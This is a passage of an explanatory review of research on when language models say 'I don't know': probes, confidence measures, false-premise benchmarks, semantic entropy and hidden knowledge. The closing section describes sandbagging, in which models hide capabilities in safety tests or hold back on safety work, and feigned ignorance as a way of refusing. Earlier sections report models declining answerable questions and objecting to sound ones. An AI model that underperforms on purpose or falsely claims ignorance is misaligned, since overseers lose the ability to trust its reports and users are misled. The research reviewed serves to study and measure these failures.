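The probe's near-perfect scores may largely reflect differences in vocabulary. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical, so the two groups differ in wording. A classifier that used only the words of each question, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87.

Wagner tested the probe trained on SelfAware on plain factual questions about real and invented countries. It still scored 0.76, though Wagner ran this test only on the smallest model. Gemma's ordinary confidence scored higher, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar countries. Confidence seems to fail mainly on faulty questions that a model answers fluently.

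Asking a model whether it knows the answer helps identify unanswerable questions, but only for some models. P(IK) is the probability a model gives, before answering, that it knows the answer. It separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models.

CREPE, a collection of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", is a harder test. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise, and because they all come from the same forum, their wording reveals much less about which ones are faulty. Wagner used 500 sound questions and 500 with a false premise.

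| AUROC for detecting a false premise | Range over the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking directly whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe | 0.69–0.73 |

The models were almost as confident when they answered questions with false premises as when they answered sound ones. The probe still beat everything else in the table, but by a much smaller margin than on SelfAware, and a probe that scores around 0.7 can block most false-premise questions only by blocking many sound ones too. On the four models where Wagner could guarantee that no more than 15% of the false-premise questions got through, the probe also blocked at least three-quarters of the sound ones.

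### Telling the model to look for faults

A user might try asking the model to check the question first. Wagner gave Llama 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply it wrongly objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections were no evidence that a premise was false.

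Wagner then used the probe to choose which questions got the instruction. With the instruction added to the 35% of questions the probe rated most suspicious, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With it added to a random 35%, Llama challenged 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions.

About 25 of every 100 questions in CREPE have a false premise. With the instruction on every question, Llama would challenge about 18 of those and 43 of the 75 sound ones, so 30% of its objections would be justified. With the probe, it would challenge about 10 of each, so half of its objections would be justified, but it would miss more of the false premises. Even a justified objection can come with a wrong correction. An automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, although it probably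 missed some good ones that were worded differently.

Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models. The models then declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. Their earlier answers to these questions had scored 0.70 on average for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.75 for the questions they kept answering. This gap is too small for the models to have given up mainly bad answers.

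### What a definite answer shows

If models often fail to object to faulty questions, a definite answer is weak evidence that the question was sound. To measure how weak, Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones so that a model couldn't do well by always declining. The questions are unanswerable for six reasons: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

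A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The results varied widely by question set. Models declined to answer nearly all the questions in one set of known unknowns, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical set. Larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training cut abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects such training targets. In some of these tests, the researchers deleted everything in a problem except its final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing facts. Giving one of the models, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention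 stayed level or fell.

The score doesn't show whether a model gave the right reason for declining, because the judge accepted a plain "I don't know", a request for more detail or an objection to the premise. One of the six reasons isn't a fault in the question, since a question about recent events may have an answer that the model never learned. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The benchmark therefore counts an honest "I don't know" to an answerable question as an error, as does the formula in Wen and colleagues' survey.

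### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

A model that answers a faulty question may have failed to detect the fault, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) raised the second possibility in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three early models passages paired with questions, some of which the passages didn't answer. The models usually answered even the unanswerable questions, yet a simple probe could identify those questions from the models' activations. A probe trained on one collection of questions also worked on others.

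Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable helped far more than it did in Wagner's experiment. On one collection, Flan-T5's score for detecting unanswerable questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6 out of 100. The hint also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by about 8 points on average. It probably helped more in this experiment because a model can check whether a passage contains an answer by reading it, whereas it can spot a false premise about the world only if it knows the relevant fact.

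In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in five open reasoning models. They used competition mathematics problems with something removed or made impossible. One asks for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without defining the operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so for 17% of the faulty problems. It invented an answer to 28%, and for the other 55% it kept reasoning until it reached its length limit, often returning to the same doubt. The best of the five, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54%.

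The researchers then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it could give a correct "I don't know" at some point in its reasoning. Because a long chain of reasoning offers many chances to say this by accident, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but the request itself told the models that the problem had a fault, so this result shows only that they could find one when told to look.

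Their probes, which classified problems as answerable or unanswerable from the model's activations during reasoning, are better evidence. Most were right over 80% of the time by the end of reasoning. When the probe classified a problem as unanswerable, Liu and colleagues warned the model that information might be missing and allowed it to stop early. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems from the same collection fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any of the five models. The activations therefore contained a signal specific enough to be useful, which the models had not been using without the warning.

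Doubts written in a model's working are a less specific signal. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer. But when the judge assessed the working as well as the answer, it also counted more abstentions on answerable questions. Training encourages models such as s1.1 to write "Wait" and criticise their own steps, whether or not anything is wrong.

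Newer open models behave much the same way. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one quantity missing. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. They still handled unanswerable questions worse than answerable ones, whereas the ordinary versions of the same models handled unanswerable questions better.

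All the reasoning models also did worse than 83 human participants. The comparison favours the people, who had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out the problem themselves, although their prompt mentioned that information might be missing.

### Questions about things that don't exist

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Then they asked 21 models about them, either directly ("Does the term actually exist?") or in a way that assumed they existed ("What does it mean?").

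The form of the question made a large difference to the error rate. The six models that saw the full set accepted that the invented thing existed in 16% of replies to the direct question, but supplied a meaning in 33% of replies to the question about meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of a sample of invented terms when asked directly, but explained 35% of them when asked what they meant. For invented names of events, places and works, it went wrong on nearly 30% with either question.

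Reasoning models did worse than others here too, but the comparison is weaker than AbstentionBench's because it doesn't pair each reasoning model with its non-reasoning version. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, however, made up fewer meanings at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one (41% against 55% for terms). Those figures leave out replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened more often when the model reasoned for longer.

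In this test, a reply such as "I'm not familiar with that term" was also weak evidence that the term was invented rather than obscure. Models that declined more questions about invented things also tended to decline more about rare but real ones (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation with common things was much weaker (0.32), though the models with the highest abstention rates on invented things also tended to decline more questions about common ones.

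A reply can also contain false information even when the model abstains. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related things in 11 of them, for example after the model had declined the original question and moved on to something similar.

### What newer models do

Reasoning doesn't always make models worse at handling faulty questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims into questions that took the claims for granted to varying degrees. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 and several open models with reasoning turned up and with it off or minimal. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with evidence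 for a false claim, they failed 37% to 70% of the time.

The two results can both be right, because this test varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, whereas AbstentionBench compared models before and after reasoning training. The tasks also differ. To reject a false claim, a model has to recall the true one, which reasoning can help it do. If the dog's weight is missing, the model has nothing to recall, and more reasoning gives it more opportunity to invent a weight.

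Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three commercial models on parts of AbstentionBench. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 68% of the faulty mathematics problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each declined 62%. None of them declined a sound problem. On these problems, a model's refusal was therefore a very reliable sign of a fault, but a model that answered could have overlooked one.

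Models from different developers differ more on BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary and published by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. For several model families, switching on reasoning lowered the score. But the set contains no sound questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Wagner found that Qwen challenged sound questions as often as false premises, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell the two apart unless it is also tested on sound questions.

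Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested whether some of the newest models abstain more often when the right answer is missing. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and asked each one twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions had an option to abstain. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. The rise was largest for OpenAI's Astra, from 63% to 74%, and Claude Fable 5.1, from 36% to 47%.

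Missing knowledge explains only part of this result. Many of the questions are obscure, and a model can notice that the right answer is missing only if it knows what the answer is. But the published scores imply that when the right answer was available, Astra chose it on about 34 of every 100 questions and chose a wrong one on only about 3. If it had abstained on those 34 once the right answer was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points instead of 11, so it must have chosen a wrong option on roughly two-thirds of them. The same calculation gives about three-quarters for Claude Fable 5.1, although more of its right answers may have been guesses. Some of the wrong options may also have been defensible, since AI models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

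Astra's abstentions are therefore a very weak sign of whether the options were faulty. If half of all questions lacked a right answer, 54% of its abstentions would be on those questions, compared with 50% if it abstained at random.

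## Do the model's words agree with its activations and its repeated answers?

An abstention is one reply to one prompt, and a small change to the wording or the options can remove it. Researchers can also estimate whether a model has an answer by asking it how sure it is, computing the probability of the words it produced, putting the same question to it many times, or examining its activations. These measures often disagree with each other, and none of them measures knowledge directly. They would be good evidence for or against an "I don't know" if they agreed.

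### How each measure works

Verbal confidence is a model's own statement of how sure it is of an answer, for example that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To measure it, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If "Oasis" takes two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the answer's probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Long answers score low by this method, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which here is √0.36 = 0.6. Both numbers depend on phrasing. "NYC" and "New York City" can both be right answers, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, so a model may split its probability between the two names even when nearly all of it is on that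 city.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True), which Moon used for the external threshold, is the probability of the token "True" when the model judges a proposed answer. P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated without a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to estimate it, using the model's sampled answers to work out which questions it could answer. A simpler version is the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether it knows the answer.

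A linear probe computes a score from the model's activations at a chosen layer and token, which form a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the score is high for one group of labelled examples and low for the other. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), for example, labels questions by having the model answer each one several times. A question counts as "Known" if every answer is right and "Unknown" if every answer is wrong.

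Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The researcher samples, say, ten answers and puts those with the same meaning in one group, usually by having a language model judge whether each of two answers implies the other. "Oasis" and "The band was Oasis" belong together. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose nine answers name Oasis and one names the Stone Roses:

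H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33.

Now suppose four name Oasis, three name the Stone Roses and three name the Happy Mondays:

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.09.

An entropy of *H* is equivalent to *e* to the power of *H* equally likely answers, which is about 1.4 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. With ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, because an answer the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35).

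| Measure | Needs a proposed answer? | What the researcher must have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Usually | The model's replies |
| Log-probability confidence | Yes | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Yes | Token probabilities |
| P(IK) | No | Token probabilities, or the model itself for the trained version |
| Probe | Depends on its training | Activations |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, several | The model's replies |

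The middle column matters for abstentions because most of these measures need an answer to assess, and a model that declines hasn't given one. To use them, a researcher first has to obtain an answer, for instance with a forced-answer test. Only P(IK) and a probe trained on questions alone can assess a declined question without an answer.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues collected verbal and log-probability confidence for the same 1,000 multiple-choice answers from each of four models. The table also gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

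| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for right answers, verbal | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| AUROC for right answers, log-probability | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gap from accuracy, verbal (points) | 24 | 27 | 16 | 19 |
| Gap from accuracy, log-probability (points) | 3 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Correlation between the two measures | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

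One measure accounts for only 10% to 19% of the variation in the other (the squared correlation). Verbal confidence also predicted whether an answer was right less well than log-probability confidence did, and in Gemma it was barely better than chance. The calibration comparison gives log-probability confidence an advantage, because the researchers had already rescaled it on a separate set of questions. When they recalibrated verbal confidence too, its gap from accuracy shrank to about 3 points or less. Its AUROC didn't improve, because recalibration changes the numbers attached to the ten phrases but not their order.

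GPT-4o's confidence, measured by log-probability, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on the main questions, compared with 0.90 on the calibration questions. Its decisions to answer or decline the main questions had an AUROC of about 0.55. The gap between its confidence and its decisions is therefore smaller than the 0.90 figure implies.

Verbal confidence, meaning the confidence a model reports when asked, still helped to predict abstention in all four models. A model may therefore abstain because its verbal confidence is low, even on a question it would have answered correctly.

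GPT-4, an older model, barely lowered its stated confidence when questions got harder. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) gave 87 people the same 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan as GPT-4, which they ran 87 times to match. From two-option to open-ended questions, people's accuracy fell from 73% to 52% and their average confidence fell from 72% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from 95% to 93%.

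Gekhman and colleagues found in early experiments that P(True) worked substantially better than asking a model to write a score. Both methods ask the model to judge its own answer, but a written score reduces the judgement to one word or number, while P(True) uses the probability the model gives to the token "True". A model that would write "True" in two cases may give it a probability of 0.55 in one and 0.99 in the other.

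### Hedges and repeated answers

Most users never ask for a confidence score, so at most they see hedges such as "I think" or "possibly". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These rates, combined with the share of hedged answers that were wrong, imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. About 17 of the 100 contained a hedge, of which 11 were wrong and 6 were right. The other 33 wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

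Some of the questions didn't name their subject, so a model had to guess it or ask. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of the 471 answers first stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

A hedge might still be honest if it matches how much the model's answers vary. Yona and colleagues measure this with a score called faithfulness. A language model rates how decisive each assertion sounds, from 0 to 1. The model's underlying confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the assertion. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average difference between these two numbers. For example, if a model answers "Oasis" without hedging, its decisiveness is 1. If nine of ten repeated answers agree, faithfulness is 0.9, and if only four agree,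 it is 0.4.

In many tests, models are confident about most of the questions, so a model that never hedged would score high. The researchers therefore give each level of confidence equal weight when they average faithfulness. If every level from 0 to 1 occurs, a model that never hedges scores 0.5 on average. A model that hedges every answer to the same middling degree, whatever its confidence, would score 0.75, because its decisiveness of 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from the right level. The best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and even 0.7 is weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its uncertainty. The score also doesn't cover a bare "I don't know", which makes no assertion about the answer.

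The same comparison is possible within a model's written reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) resamples individual steps and asks a model whether each new step is consistent with the original. The researchers also tried prompts that encourage hedging, and one of them improved the models' accuracy in preliminary tests, so asking a model to express doubt may change its answers as well as its wording.

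Small models can change their answers often without ever saying they don't know. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions twice, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option the second time. The models rarely chose it, and in several tests never did, but they often switched from one real option to another. Of the questions Qwen3-4B first got wrong on one benchmark, it switched to "I don't know" on 2 and to a different real option on 21.

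The researchers turned this into a rule that withholds any answer that changes between the two prompts. On average, the models first got about 60 of every 100 questions right. The rule withheld 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A cut-off on token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, withheld 8 wrong answers and 5 right ones. About two-thirds of the answers withheld by either method were wrong, but the rule withheld more than twice as many wrong answers as the cut-off. Some of the changes may have come from the layout, because the new option was inserted at a random place and shifted the ones after it. Even so, these models' failure to say "I don't know" was poor evidence that they had a settled answer.

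### What the activations add

Verbal and log-probability confidence overlap little, so each might reflect part of a fuller signal inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the model's activations at the last token before its answer, after it had processed the question and the four options, and trained linear probes on these activations to predict both kinds of confidence.

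At the best middle layer, the probes explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% in log-probability confidence. Each probe predicted its measure much better than the other confidence measure could. Adding that other measure to the probe barely improved the prediction, which suggests that the activations already contained nearly all the information the two measures share.

The activations also show where this confidence came from. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that chatbots can use cues in a task, such as how hard that kind of question usually is, but almost certainly lack the human experience of struggling to remember something. Gemma can't have relied only on the kind of question, since its activations showed almost no trace of its confidence before it read the options. Once it read them, it could have used both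 real knowledge and superficial cues.

This fuller signal was no better at identifying right answers. A probe trained to predict whether Gemma would be right reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.62 for log-probability confidence in the same analysis. The part of the probe's prediction that the confidence measures didn't contain predicted abstention about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51).

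After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, the activations still predicted, with an AUROC of 0.77, which questions Gemma would later decline. Accounting for difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the options barely reduced the AUROC. The researchers don't know what other information in the activations predicts abstention. They recorded the activations before the model had any option to decline, so the information can't be a reaction to that option. A probe could therefore predict "I don't know" quite well while detecting something other than a lack of knowledge.

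Probes can score above 0.59, and one of Wagner's probes for right and wrong answers reached 0.88. How well a probe works also depends on which tokens its activations come from. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found a strong signal of correctness immediately after the prompt. The signal weakened as the model wrote its reply, then peaked at the tokens containing the answer, such as a name within a full sentence. Using those tokens improved error-detection methods on almost every set of questions.

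*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) studied 12 models by blocking the flow of information from key words in the question and checking whether a probe's predictions changed. It distinguishes a signal that depends on the question from one that comes from the generated answer itself. An abstention contains no answer tokens, so a probe can use only the first signal unless the researcher supplies candidate answers. High scores from probes on written answers therefore don't show how well a probe would work on abstentions.

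### A probe against entropy when the model may decline

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) includes abstentions in a direct comparison. It uses first-token entropy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, which requires no repeated sampling. Its probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

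The researchers gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompt allowed "I don't know" and included an example of that reply to a question about an invented person. For each question, each model gave one main reply, using the most likely token at each step, and five sampled replies. The researchers counted a correct answer as reachable if any of the six replies was right. The models declined to answer 57% to 78% of the questions and got 11% to 21% right.

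| Groups to tell apart | Result (differences in AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Wrong main answers, with or without a reachable right one | Probe better in Llama (by 0.13) and Gemma (0.17), but not in Qwen |
| The same, with abstentions included | Probe better in all three, by 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Wrong answers the model often repeats or rarely repeats | Entropy better in Llama and Gemma, with no clear difference in Qwen |
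| All questions, with or without a reachable right answer | Probe better in Llama (by 0.15) and Gemma (0.11), equal in Qwen |

Once the comparison included abstentions, first-token entropy was close to or below chance in Llama and Gemma. A possible reason is that entropy is low whenever the model has settled on a reply, even if that reply is an abstention. If a model gives 95% of its probability to the token that begins "I don't know" and 5% to one alternative, the entropy is 0.20, the same as if the 95% went to the first token of "Oasis". If the model abstains most firmly on questions where none of its samples contains the right answer, low entropy is a sign that it lacks the answer, and a measure that treats low entropy as confidence will rank the questions backwards.

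The probe's advantage is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Llama abstained on 82% of the questions labeled as having no reachable answer, Qwen on 92% and Gemma on 68%. The researchers note that the simplest direction they derived from these labels, the difference between the two groups' average activations, mainly separates questions the model will decline from those it will answer correctly. If a model knew an answer but declined all six times, the labels would count that answer as unreachable, and a probe trained on them would learn to treat such false abstentions as true ones.

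Some false abstentions were visible because the model declined in its main reply but gave the right answer in a sample. The probe ranked these questions better than entropy did. But a probe that detected only how likely the model was to decline would do the same, since the model is less likely to decline questions it answers in some samples than questions it never answers. To find out whether the probe detects anything more than this, the researchers would have to take samples without allowing the model to decline, then test the probe on the questions the model had originally declined.

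Five samples also miss many right answers. If the model gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples will be right, and at 15% the chance is still 44%. With more sampling, some of the questions counted as having no reachable answer would have moved to the other group.

### Facts that even 1,000 samples miss

Sampling more answers doesn't always turn up the correct one. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For about one in six of those questions, or 9% of the total, the probe still ranked the true answer first. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these true answers probably had an even lower probability. The ten samples used to compute semantic entropy would almost never include them.

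Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, which they define by comparing two kinds of scoring method. External methods use only token probabilities, such as the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Internal methods can use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than every external method does, by a statistically significant margin.

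When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than when the model wrote its most likely answer. They estimate that accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had produced the correct answers that the probe would have ranked first.

The probe's results may overstate how much the models knew. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 questions concerning the same four relationships as the test: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author. The probe might have learned what right answers to such questions tend to be like. For example, a preference for large record labels would sometimes put the true label first even if the model had no information about the performer. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing relationships whose answers are hard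 to guess, but they didn't eliminate it.

The other concern is that the experiment used only one wording of each question, because sampling took so much compute, while their definition averages over every way of asking it. Some of the hidden facts might not pass Calderon and colleagues' stricter test, which asks about each fact in several ways and in both directions. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model has no trace of a fact it never states.

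### What else a probe could be detecting

Researchers usually train a probe on labels derived from the model's own answers, so when the probe and repeated sampling agree, part of that agreement comes from the training. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* labels a question "Known" only if the model answers it correctly every time, and "Unknown" only if it answers incorrectly every time. Probes predicted these labels accurately, with most of the improvement coming in the early and middle layers. But questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong fit neither label, and those are the questions on which a user would most need a reliable measure.

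A probe can also succeed by using features of the question. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones, so a probe that detects fame will predict errors even if it can't tell which facts the model knows about a famous person. Wagner found a similar problem with probes for answerability, where the words of a question largely predicted whether it was answerable. Sadeghi and Becker's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They used ordinary text to fit a linear map between two models' activations, then used the map to transfer the probe for questions with no reachable answer. The transferred probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe, although the models agreed only moderately about which questions they could answer. The probe may detect something general, such as obscurity, or different models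 may represent their own ignorance in similar ways.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a wrong answer that the model recalls through a strong association could look much like a right one to a probe of those states. Such a probe would fail in cases like Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, a real researcher whom the model linked to a famous paper by other people.

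Finally, the model may not use the information that a probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker compared the direction that works best as a probe with the direction that works best for steering. For truthfulness, the best probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97. However, adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the models' preference for true answers less than adding the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The effect was only 21% to 64% as large when both changes disturbed unrelated text equally. In Gemma, that difference steered more effectively even though it was a poor probe (AUROC 0.60).

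The gap was smaller for abstention. Adding the direction of the best probe for "no correct answer" raised abstention on unstable wrong answers 73% to 100% as much as adding the difference in averages did. This probe therefore detects something close to a factor that affects whether the model declines. That is expected, because its training labels included many abstentions, and it doesn't show whether the model declines because it lacks the answer.

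### Stable errors and stable abstentions

Comparing repeated answers avoids the problem of labels, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Sadeghi and Becker counted the wrong answers that a model repeated in at least four of five further samples, and those it repeated in at most two. In both groups, all six replies to each question were wrong.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
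|---|---|---|---|
| Right main answers | 845 | 472 | 644 |
| Wrong, repeated at least four times | 259 | 83 | 576 |
| Wrong, repeated at most twice | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Highest possible share of repeated answers that are right | 77% | 85% | 53% |

The last row assumes that the model repeated all its right answers at least four times, so the true shares are probably lower. At best, a repeated answer from Gemma was right about half the time. Semantic entropy would be low for most of these stable errors, so a cut-off on it would not flag them.

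Stable errors were also hard to turn into abstentions. When the researchers steered the models towards the activations typical of questions with no reachable answer, abstention on unstable errors rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. On stable errors it rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. On questions the models had been getting right it rose by 7, 3 and 1 points, so in Llama and Gemma steering affected stable errors about as little as right answers. Pushing the activations in a random direction also raised abstention on unstable errors, by at most 9 points, so part of the steering effect on them came from their instability.

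A model can decline just as consistently. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, models that had declined a problem declined it again on three further attempts about two-thirds of the time, including on some problems they could solve. If ten replies all amount to "I don't know", they form a single group and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical answers. Leaving abstentions out of the calculation doesn't solve this, because nine abstentions and one "Oasis" would leave only one answer, and the entropy would again be 0.

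A researcher can get around this by removing the option to decline before sampling. If nine of ten forced answers then name Oasis, the model had a settled answer that it was not giving. If the answers split four, three and three, the abstention probably reflected real uncertainty, though one of the three answers may still be right. A settled answer also has to be checked against the facts, because the ten replies alone don't show whether it is correct. When Gemma was free to decline but answered anyway, its repeated answers were right about half the time, and there is no reason to expect better odds on the questions it declined.

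## Do models ever pretend not to know?

A model pretends not to know when it has an answer it would normally give, but something makes it claim to have none. A model that declines a question and then answers it correctly when forced may only have been too cautious. The cause of pretending could be an instruction in the prompt, training by the developer, or a goal of the model's own, such as avoiding a consequence of answering. The user may see the same words in each case. An instruction applies only while it is in the prompt, but a trained habit carries over from one prompt to the next. A model with its own reason to hide an answer might do so only when doing so served its goal, for instance during a safety test.

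Most research on the subject concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) credits the concept to van der Weij and colleagues and distinguishes two forms. A model may hide a capability in a test for dangerous abilities, so that its developers don't restrict its use. It may also hold back effort on work that matters for safety, such as checking code for security flaws. A sandbagging model could write "I don't know", but most experiments have instead measured whether models give wrong answers or leave out what they found.

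### "I won't say" and "I have no information"

*Refusal Steering* (2025) lists "Feigned Ignorance/Amnesia" as a separate type of refusal, in which a model avoids a topic by pretending not to know well-established facts. Saying "I have no information about that" is more misleading than saying "I can't discuss that", because the user may conclude that there is nothing to find instead of looking elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to explain evolution replies that it is drawing a blank and suggests a biology textbook. Few users would believe that, but they would have less reason to doubt a model that claimed to know nothing about an obscure dissident.

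Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from several countries to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. They sorted the refusals into error messages, canned messages that appeared word for word in many replies, and refusals the model wrote itself. They assume that errors and canned messages come from separate filtering software, and the rest from the model's training. In one refusal from the last group, the model wrote that it had no "access to actual data on people". The models described most of the other people, although this refusal sounds like it reports a technical limit.

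Some claims of ignorance were probably honest. When asked about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, Mistral's model replied that it worked only from training data up to 2023. Noels and colleagues accept that such replies may reflect a real gap in the model's knowledge. They add that a model could have invented a biography instead, so declining might also mean that its developers had made it more cautious about certain people. The wording of the reply isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

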